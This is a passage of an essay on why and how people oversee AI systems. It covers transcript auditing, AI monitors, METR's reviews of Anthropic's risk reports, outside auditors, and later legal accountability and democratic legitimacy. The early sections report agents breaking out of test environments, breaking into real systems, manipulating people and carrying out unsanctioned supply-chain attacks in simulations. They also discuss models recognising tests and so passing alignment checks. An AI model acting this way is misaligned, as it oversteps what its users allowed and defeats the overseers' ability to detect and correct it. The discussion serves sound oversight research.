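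These records let auditors judge an agent's conduct without knowing whether its final output was correct. METR (2026) plots known incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond the boundaries its user intended (overreach). An agent that breaks out of its test environment to get an answer would score high on overreach even if the answer is correct.

There are too many records for people to read without help from AI. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, which would take one person more than 900 years to read at one minute each, without breaks. But if Claude checks Claude, the two may share blind spots. Using another company's model should reduce this problem, though Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that it would not remove it. The overseers should at least test the AI reader on known examples. UK AISI did so with an AI monitor that looked for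 cheating in its evaluations, comparing the monitor's findings with cases that people had identified by hand. It still treated the monitor's counts as a lower bound. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

The overseers also need the power to halt deployment, because overriding a single output does little good if other copies of the model would do the same thing. This power must cover use inside the company as well as public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges catastrophic harm from external use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. A model that writes the developer's code and helps train its successors may have far more access than any customer would give it, and it has that access before the public launch.

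### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed public examples of an outsider checking a company's claims about misalignment. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised some of them as tests. The tests had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which suggested to METR that there was more to find. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

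Anthropic supports that rating with several claims. It thinks its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment across all their behavior. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It also expects safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm, but calls successful mitigation only "somewhat likely" when misalignment is both pervasive and undetected.

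Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that undetected, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of those models' alignment. It says that each reason makes such misalignment unlikely or somewhat unlikely. Together they can make a strong case, provided that they don't all fail at once. But misaligned models that recognise tests could pass the current assessment, and could have passed earlier ones, which would undermine at least two of the reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale.

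In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples left out of the public one, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They did not have the wider access to company systems that METR staff later received. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

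The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment being low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. The models would probably have been unable to cause a catastrophe even if their aims were bad. This is reassuring, but it isn't evidence that their aims are good.

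On that second question, Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it arose. Examples withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's agreement with the "low" rating conveys little of this criticism.

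The review's narrow basis limits what it can establish in either direction. Reviewers who work from a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't easily find events that the company overlooked. For example, no reader of a report based on Anthropic's first scan could have known about the transcripts that the scan missed.

Limited capabilities may not be reassuring for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI systems might take over much of the work of developing AI. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had chosen as an early warning.

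### Outside auditors

Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access. From October 2026, six METR staff could use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them hardware and office space, and kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This comes close to what detecting misalignment requires, because the evaluators can investigate directly instead of relying on the company's account.

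Deeper access can make a review's conclusions harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and described what was missing, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. The lighter review in October had no such gaps, but its reviewers had seen less evidence.

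In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and Gyges finds the comparison misleading.

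METR's willingness to call a risk report inadequate suggests that it doesn't merely approve what it sees. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can find a problem and publish a warning, but the arrangement doesn't let it stop Anthropic from using a model. A bank supervisor, by contrast, acts for a regulator with legal powers. An embedded evaluator could have similar power if the law or a binding contract required the company to pause a model's use after certain findings.

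Governments have begun to ask for outside audits. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments included working with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist.

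The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the Illinois statute as the first in America to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The requirement starts in 2028. A legal obligation is harder to withdraw than an invitation, which addresses part of Gyges's complaint. How well the audits detect misalignment will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its written safety procedures may not learn whether those procedures would reveal a model with the wrong aims. Annual audits are also infrequent when a new model can arrive every few months.

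An auditor who works with several companies can also discover that they have the same problem, which no single company's safety team is well placed to notice. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Is the risk speculative?

Sceptics can point to thin evidence for the more alarming kind of misalignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models for sabotage of research and found no confirmed instances. The July incident also has a partly mundane explanation. AISI had set up the exercise incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution, and told Cyber Daily that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It had not been clear to AISI beforehand that models with alignment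 training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people.

Anthropic once took a similar position on the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes a letter from the company to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that position. On this view, the remedy is careful test design and ordinary computer security, and specialists who search for hidden aims would be looking for something that nobody has shown to exist.

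A misconfiguration explains how a model got the opportunity to do harm, but not why the model took it. The conduct is not unique to one company's models. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The sceptics are right that these cases look like reckless pursuit of a task rather than a lasting plan against human interests, but such recklessness can do serious damage if the agent is capable enough. The lack of evidence for anything worse also comes partly from tests whose sensitivity METR doubts.

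A more moderate objection is that the risk is real but can be handled by testing models before release. Such testing is useful because testers can create dangerous situations on purpose and find problems before customers depend on the product. AISI, for example, learned how Mythos 5 might behave from a test rather than from an attack on a customer.

Testing before release is useful but leaves gaps. Developers use models internally before the public sees them, a model that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards, and customers will connect it to tools and data that no tester thought of. Testing itself also needs oversight, since AISI's agents acted against real people during a test. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of one model at the moment of release. A small team that keeps studying logs and incidents costs far less than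 a person who approves every decision, so a company loses comparatively little if the sceptics turn out to be right.

### What would end this oversight

This kind of oversight should continue until researchers have a validated way to rule out misalignment. High accuracy isn't enough, because a system with the wrong aims may still be very accurate. To validate a method, researchers would have to show that it reliably finds misaligned aims they had deliberately planted in models. It would have to work even when a model can recognise a test or when the aims appear only in unusual contexts. It would also have to keep working as models become more capable.

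Rising capability tightens the requirement. The chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is roughly the chance that a model has dangerous aims multiplied by the chance that it could carry them out:

risk = *P*(dangerous aims) × *P*(catastrophe, given dangerous aims)

Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 risk that a model causes a catastrophe. If a model with dangerous aims would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, the company can tolerate a 10 percent chance that the model has such aims. If a later model with dangerous aims would have a 1 in 10 chance, the company's tests must show that the probability of such aims is at most 0.1 percent, a hundred times lower than before, to keep the risk the same.

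Under the break-even formula for catching errors, by contrast, review becomes less worthwhile as a system gets more accurate, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct. A company could therefore be right to stop checking a model's individual answers while assigning more people to examine the model's aims.

Some systems can meet the condition without major research advances. A program that reads invoices and has no access to the internet, other software or payments could do little damage whatever its aims, so a brief check that those limits still hold may be enough. If somebody connects the program to the company's bank account, it needs a full investigation again.

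## Oversight to assign accountability

Even a system that rarely errs and has harmless aims will sometimes hurt someone, and that person will want to know who is responsible. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear consequences for it. People who defend oversight on this ground have to show that someone should answer for the decision and that an AI can't, but they don't have to show that a reviewer improves it.

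There is a strong case for holding humans accountable for what an AI does. A court can't order an AI to pay damages, because an AI owns nothing and has no legal standing. Its developer can retrain or delete it, but this probably doesn't punish it. An AI will give reasons for its output if asked, but they may not match how it reached that output, and nobody can hold it to a promise to do better. Organisations would also behave worse if they could blame their software. For example, a benefits agency would have a strong incentive to automate the accusations it found hardest to defend if it expected no one to answer for them.

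### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns from experience weakens both conditions, because its programmers didn't write the rules it ends up following and its operators can't predict them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which it can't justly blame anyone.

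The gap is narrower than this suggests. A lender whose model wrongly refuses 2 percent of good applicants can't predict which people it will wrong next month, but it knows it will wrong some. The lender chose to use the model anyway and can answer for that choice. The gap is therefore limited to harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected.

The law can also make people pay for harm without proving that they were at fault. Employers pay for damage their staff do at work, and manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. This can compensate the victim, but compensation is only part of accountability. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided Matthias's gap into four. Learning systems can make it hard to find anyone who deserves blame, anyone who can explain the decision to the person it affected, any official who can justify it to the public, and anyone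 who feels a duty to prevent the next harm. An insurance payment does little to close the last three gaps.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier set out what it would take to close the gap, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
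- *Tracing*: its actions can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

Michigan's fraud program failed the tracking condition because fraud is penalised for the intent to cheat, and the program accused people whether or not they had that intent. Whether it met the tracing condition is harder to judge. The investigators who confirmed its findings were easy to identify, but the officials who chose the wage-averaging rule were in a better position to understand what the rule would do.

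Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A well-designed system could meet both while running on its own, provided a well-informed person is in charge of it. A clerk who approves outputs without understanding them meets neither. This matters for oversight design because people often assume that making someone accountable for a decision means having them sign off on it.

### The moral crumple zone

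A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

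The standard example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Vasquez was distracted by a phone and had looked down for most of the six seconds before the crash. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

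The NTSB also found several failures at Uber. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second to prevent needless stops, and it sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked recordings of the drivers.

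Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family.

Vasquez was partly to blame, because her whole job was to watch the road and an attentive driver might well have seen Herzberg and braked. But long hours in a car that nearly always drives itself encourage automation bias, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have helped. If only the driver faces charges, other companies learn that they can reduce their legal exposure by putting someone in the driver's seat, and they have much less reason to improve emergency braking.

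### Tying liability to control

One reply to Elish is to make liability follow control. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a tool from the theory of computation to separate real control from the appearance of it. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult, and ask whether the person's answers can change what the program goes on to produce. This gives three kinds of arrangement:

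- *Trivial monitoring*: the person can only let the machine continue or stop it.
- *Endpoint action*: the machine does its work, asks one question that matters and returns the person's answer as the result.
- *Involved interaction*: the machine and the person pass the work back and forth, with more than one question that matters.

If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, choosing one is an endpoint action. If the driver works with the planner to set the departure time, the stops and the type of road, the driver is fully involved. The number of questions the driver answers doesn't by itself show how involved the driver is, because the program might not use the answers.

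Chiodo and colleagues want the law to recognise these differences when it assigns responsibility, so that the human doesn't become a scapegoat. They also identify a trade-off they consider unavoidable. Involved interaction makes the result easier to explain, because each question that matters reveals something about what the machine is doing, but it also makes responsibility harder to attribute. If a driver and a planner settle on a bad route over ten exchanges, each has shaped what the other did next. An organisation that wants clear attribution may therefore prefer a single decision at the end, but it will then learn less about how the machine reached its result.

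Their list of ways in which such arrangements fail is also a useful guide to who should answer for what. It has five categories, and only one of them is about the overseer. At least four apply to the Tempe crash, as the table shows. (The fifth is failure at the interface between person and machine, such as a confusing display.)

| Kind of failure | What went wrong in Tempe | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
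| Machine | The software never predicted Herzberg's path | Uber's engineers |
| Process and workflow | One driver instead of two; an alert too late to use; few checks on drivers | Uber's managers and engineers |
| Human | The driver was looking at a phone | Vasquez |
| Outside circumstances | Arizona did little to supervise the testing | The state |

The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta turns the same idea into a test for civil courts, in an article that Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises. Comparing Spain and France, Silva Urdaneta proposes that a person effectively controls an AI-assisted decision only if they have:

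- access to the relevant information;
- a working understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it; and
- effective power to intervene.

A court would then ask whether the person used this capacity. Vasquez could see the road and had a brake pedal, so under this test the driver probably bears some of the fault. A clerk whose manager disciplines anyone who disagrees with the software doesn't meet the third condition, and shouldn't be liable for agreeing with the software.

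Silva Urdaneta adds that poor oversight creates liability only if it contributed to the harm, and that an overseer's lack of control doesn't automatically make the deployer or developer liable. The court has to determine who controlled the relevant conditions.

Causation will often be hard to prove, because nobody can be sure that a careful reviewer would have noticed the mistake. Silva Urdaneta points to the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a court compensates the victim for losing an opportunity to avoid the harm. If a wrong decision costs someone €10,000 and a proper review would have had a 60 percent chance of catching it, the victim might recover €6,000. An organisation that tests its reviewers with seeded faults would have evidence for that percentage, though the evidence could be used against it.

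### Can a penalty prove that the oversight is real?

Raising the penalties for individual reviewers can easily backfire, even if accountability gives people a reason to be careful. Reviewers who face punishment only for missed errors will object too often. If their employer punishes them only for overruling the machine wrongly, their safest course is to approve everything.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) formally models a different problem, which arises when penalties fall on the company that sells the work. Suppose a consultancy sells a report written by AI and promises that a human expert stands behind it. The client can't tell from the report whether the expert exists or could still do the work without AI. But the consultancy can promise to pay a large sum if the report fails, which would be expensive for a firm with no real expert to fix bad work.

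The promised sum has to be large because clients can't prove every failure. If the report is worth *v* to the client, and the client can establish a failure with probability *θ*, the sum *L* must satisfy:

*L* ≥ *v*/*θ*

With a report worth £90,000 and a 60 percent chance of proving a failure (*θ* = 0.6), the promised sum must be at least £150,000. It cannot exceed what the firm can pay or what a court will enforce. If courts enforce at most *m* times the client's loss, the promise can work only when *m* is at least 1/*θ*, or about 1.67 in this example. If a court allowed only compensation for the loss (*m* = 1), the promise would be useless unless every failure could be proved. Failures are also harder to prove when the AI that checks the work uses the same underlying model as the AI that produced it.

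Bauer's main point is that *m* isn't fixed. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English courts have enforced a penalty clause unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Here that interest would be having a capable human in reserve. Clients pay for this only if firms can prove they offer it, which firms can do only if courts enforce large enough clauses. The expected multiple can therefore settle at either of two levels. In Bauer's calibration for England, if firms and clients expect courts to enforce more than about 1.77 times the loss, the multiple rises to a level at which the promises work. If they expect less, it falls back to plain compensation and the promises stop working. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push the market to the lower level, and bringing the insurance back would not by itself reverse the fall.

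This result is conditional. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the numbers instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. The result still shows that making a company promise more money isn't a simple way to guarantee real oversight. If the sum is too small, it isn't evidence of real oversight, and if it is too large, the company may be unable to pay it or a court may refuse to enforce it.

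### Holding the firm or a senior manager responsible

Some regulators doubt that accountability needs a person in every decision. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. At roundtables in late 2025, companies had told the Bank of England (2026) that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. They had an interest in saying so because reviewers are expensive, but an agent that takes thousands of small steps an hour does leave little for a person to approve.

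The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published in June, takes a similar position. Besides human-in-the-loop, on-the-loop and over-the-loop arrangements, it lists a "kill switch" and a right of appeal for customers as forms of human oversight. It says that machines may do most of the monitoring in some cases, but that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI in financial services* (2026), reads the report as placing that accountability on the board and senior management.

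Britain's Senior Managers Regime already makes named executives in financial firms personally accountable for their areas and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains that individual accountability matters because a firm in a technological race might treat fines as a cost of doing business, while an executive whose own career is at risk is less likely to.

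Mills expects the regime to work less well as AI does more. The review describes five roles for the human: operator, collaborator, consultant (the AI recommends and the human decides), approver (the AI prepares an action and the human authorises it) and observer (the AI acts within limits and the human watches the results). According to the review, the regime works well for the first three. When people only approve or observe, it may be harder for regulators to tell who was responsible in practice and for managers to exercise meaningful control.

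Matthias's gap also appears higher up in the organisation. If a manager took every reasonable step and an opaque model still harmed customers, the manager has a good defence and no one is at fault. Mills recommends clearer guidance on which steps are reasonable, and thinks better tools for checking models could help managers take those steps. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) offered examples of good and poor practice in October, but the following month the lawyer David Rundle still described an "accountability gap" in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to cut the number of roles that face enhanced checks. This needn't reduce responsibility, but firms will still have to make clear which executive is responsible for each AI system.

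Responsibility at the top has other weaknesses. A firm may go bankrupt before its victims collect compensation, and a large institution can take years to admit a mistake, as Michigan's claimants discovered. A senior manager can't explain why the model refused a particular customer. This may not matter much when the software applies the same rule to everybody, because explaining the rule explains every case. It matters more when a decision calls for judgement about one person.

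### Why doctors might keep responsibility for treatment

Medicine involves many such decisions. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, and they welcome further improvement, but they argue that clinicians should remain accountable for treatment however accurate the diagnosis becomes.

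Their argument depends on a difference between diagnosis, which is right or wrong, and treatment, which involves choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses or difficult home lives, and patients may want something other than what the trial measured. Good doctors therefore sometimes depart from the textbook answer, and Parsons and Rodman write that "someone must answer for that deviation". They also think a doctor who will answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

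That last claim is plausible, but it doesn't always favour the patient. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. The commentary is also an argument about roles, and it offers no evidence that patients do better when a clinician is accountable for the decision. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a *JAMA* article that takes the opposite view. The former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-writers think AI is, or soon will be, better than doctors at both diagnosis and choosing treatments, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse.

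Parsons and Rodman could reply that a better recommendation doesn't settle which risks a patient should accept. If an AI correctly calculates that surgery offers a longer life but a higher chance of lasting pain, the patient still has to choose, and many will want to choose with someone who shares responsibility for the outcome. This argument is much less persuasive for routine care. Few people need a doctor to take personal responsibility for renewing the same blood-pressure tablets, and Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, carries malpractice insurance for it.

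Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only while the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result. A hospital that gives a doctor two minutes to countersign an AI's treatment plan keeps the doctor liable but removes the reasoning that justified the liability.

### A named person with a record

Oversight for accountability needs a named person. A pool of reviewers may be fine for catching errors, since it doesn't matter which of them notices a mistake. But when a pool shares responsibility, each member can reasonably say that someone else handled the important part. The FSB suggests that institutions keep a "responsibility matrix" showing who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. It also recommends that the staff who monitor a system should not have helped to build it. This makes monitoring more objective, but the matrix should still name the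 people who made the design choices, or the monitor will take the blame for them.

The named person needs the authority to refuse and must be able to use it safely. Following the machine is usually easier to defend than overruling it, so an employer should protect staff who disagree with it for documented reasons, even when the machine was right.

The person also needs time. If a case takes 20 minutes to understand, one person can answer for about 21 cases in a seven-hour day. Someone who signs off on 400 a day has about a minute for each and can't honestly explain any of them later. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that agencies which adopt AI to save time create these conditions, and that a reviewer can be formally responsible while deferring to the machine in practice. An agency that can't give reviewers 20 minutes per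 case would do better to drop the signature and name the manager who runs the system as the accountable person.

Finally, the organisation should record the AI's output, the software version, the evidence and any warnings on the screen, how long the case was open, and the reviewer's reasons. Silva Urdaneta treats this kind of traceability as evidence of control rather than a form of it, which seems right, since keeping a record doesn't give a reviewer any power over the decision. The record is still useful for showing that a reviewer lacked that power. A victim can also use it to show that a reviewer ignored a clear warning, or a reviewer can use it to show that the warning never appeared. Logging each exchange should also ease the trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues describe, because it helps to separate the person's contribution from the machine's.

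### When the law places liability elsewhere

This kind of oversight can end once the law holds someone other than the named reviewer responsible for the decision, whatever the system's error rate. Where the law already holds the manufacturer responsible, a system that errs often may still need reviewers to catch its mistakes, but not to take the blame for them.

European law doesn't yet go this far. According to Bauer, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has no successor planned. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which will help some claimants by letting courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who is refused a loan or wrongly accused of fraud because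 of a program's output will usually have to seek compensation under other laws. A law meant to replace the reviewer should also make someone responsible for explaining the decision, because compensation doesn't settle who must do so.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer. When an authorised car is driving itself, a company is responsible for how it drives, and the person behind the wheel is immune from prosecution for most driving offences. The immunity can end if the car asks the person to take over and they don't respond in time. How well it protects them will therefore depend largely on how long the law gives them to respond, since a warning as late as the one in Tempe would leave them to blame for a crash they had too little time to prevent.

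## Oversight to secure democratic legitimacy

A decision has democratic legitimacy when it rests on authority that the public has granted, can inspect and can withdraw. Someone can be accountable for a decision without having had the right to make it. Suppose a company ran a state's benefits system with software that made almost no mistakes, and named an executive who apologised for the few that occurred and compensated the people affected. Claimants would have accuracy and accountability, but they could still object that nobody had asked the public whether this company should decide who gets help, and that voters had no way to remove it.

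The democratic case for human oversight is strongest when AI exercises public power. A court, tax office or welfare agency can take money or liberty from people who never agreed to deal with it. Citizens can accept this power as equals because they jointly control these institutions. A more accurate AI system may improve decisions without giving citizens that control.

### Why accuracy doesn't confer authority

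*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without them being able to shape yours. Lazar asks what the power is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it, and argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. Accuracy mostly helps with the first question. A program that detects fraud perfectly might still apply unpublished rules, or belong to a firm that nobody authorised.

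AI makes the question of who decides more pressing because it concentrates power. American courts use a privately owned program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Lazar notes that before such software existed, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the company's chief executive could do so by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

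Authority also has to be visible. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The computer did select this person, but they can't prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them authority over anyone. Lazar therefore proposes a "publicity requirement" that reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine that the people who govern them have the right to do so and are following the rules. Without this, citizens also can't withdraw their permission, because they don't know what they have permitted.

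One objection is that results matter more than explanations when the stakes are high. A patient would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, and doctors whom patients have reason to trust and who share their interests. Governments often lack these advantages. No trial can show what a defendant held in jail would have done if released. This reply allows for more secrecy or complexity where results are easy to verify, so it will apply to fewer systems as testing improves, whereas the argument about the dictator doesn't depend on testing.

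### What the public is owed and what the affected person is owed

Arguments about legitimacy often combine the claim that the public is owed control over a system's goals and rules with the claim that anyone affected by a decision is owed reasons, a hearing and perhaps a human decision. A government can meet either obligation while ignoring the other. For example, a legislature might openly debate and approve a program that rejects applications without explanation, or an agency might give every applicant a courteous interview under rules that no elected body has seen.

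The public's claim is strong because engineers can't choose a system's goals on technical grounds alone. Suppose 500 of 10,000 benefit claimants are cheating. On a strict setting, a program catches 400 of them and accuses 300 innocent people. On a lenient setting, it catches 250 and accuses 50. The lenient setting makes fewer mistakes in total, 300 against 400, but the strict one does less harm if missing a cheat is more than about 1.7 times as bad as accusing an innocent person. No test can determine how bad each mistake is relative to the other, and if nobody answerable to voters decides, an engineer will do so by choosing a default.

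Lazar argues that explanations are owed first to the political community. If an agency correctly refuses a claim it had no authority to decide, the claimant may have no complaint, but everyone else does. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices using an income-averaging rule much like Michigan's. An explanation of the system showed that it was applying a rule it should not have been applying. A letter setting out only the arithmetic of one person's debt could easily have hidden this.

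A human signature on a ruling may not satisfy the affected person's claim. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and other evidence, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would receive a ruling signed by a person, but the reasons in it might never have been that person's. Because only disagreement would lead to an investigation, a busy referee would also have a motive to agree.

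A right to challenge the ruling would help the claimant more than the signature does. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes such a right for individuals, modelled on due process, to be used alongside regulation of whole systems.

### The threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gives the best-known argument that AI could drain public decisions of their legitimacy. An *algocracy* is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. (Danaher doesn't mean that machines seize power for themselves.) The argument is short:

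1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher adapts this from the philosopher David Estlund's argument about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes alone made authority legitimate, people would have to hand power to whoever produced them most reliably. Estlund had human experts in mind, but the same reasoning would favour a sufficiently good machine.

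Danaher expects the loss to be gradual, and illustrates it with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each item to any free shelf, so unrelated products sit side by side and workers can't find anything without the computer's directions. They know the system saves space but can't follow how it works. Citizens and officials could end up in the same position, knowing what a program is for but unable to question how it decides.

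Danaher doubts that human review would be an effective remedy. Some systems are too complex for anyone to review. Where review is possible, most citizens and judges would need specialists to explain the system to them, and would rarely have the confidence to challenge the explanation. Experts would then rule in place of algorithms. People already defer to experts, but Danaher considers this a compromise worth escaping if possible, and argues that data-mining technology may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Still, Danaher doesn't want to dismantle the systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and might be less biased than officials. The value of people understanding the systems therefore has to be weighed against these benefits.

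*The Root of Algocratic Illegitimacy* objects that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties. Even if this is true of software, a welfare agency has the same duties whether it uses software or paper files, and it violates them if it can't say what rule it applied.

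Danaher's demand for comprehension can also be made more modest. Few citizens understand the whole tax code, but hardly anyone would call taxation illegitimate for that reason. Danaher asks for more than a general account of a system's purpose, but less than a full technical explanation. Lazar's version is easier to apply because it specifies that citizens need to know which rules and evidence the system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. A government could publish much of this information, and having an official approve each output would add very little to it.

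### Is there a right to a human decision?

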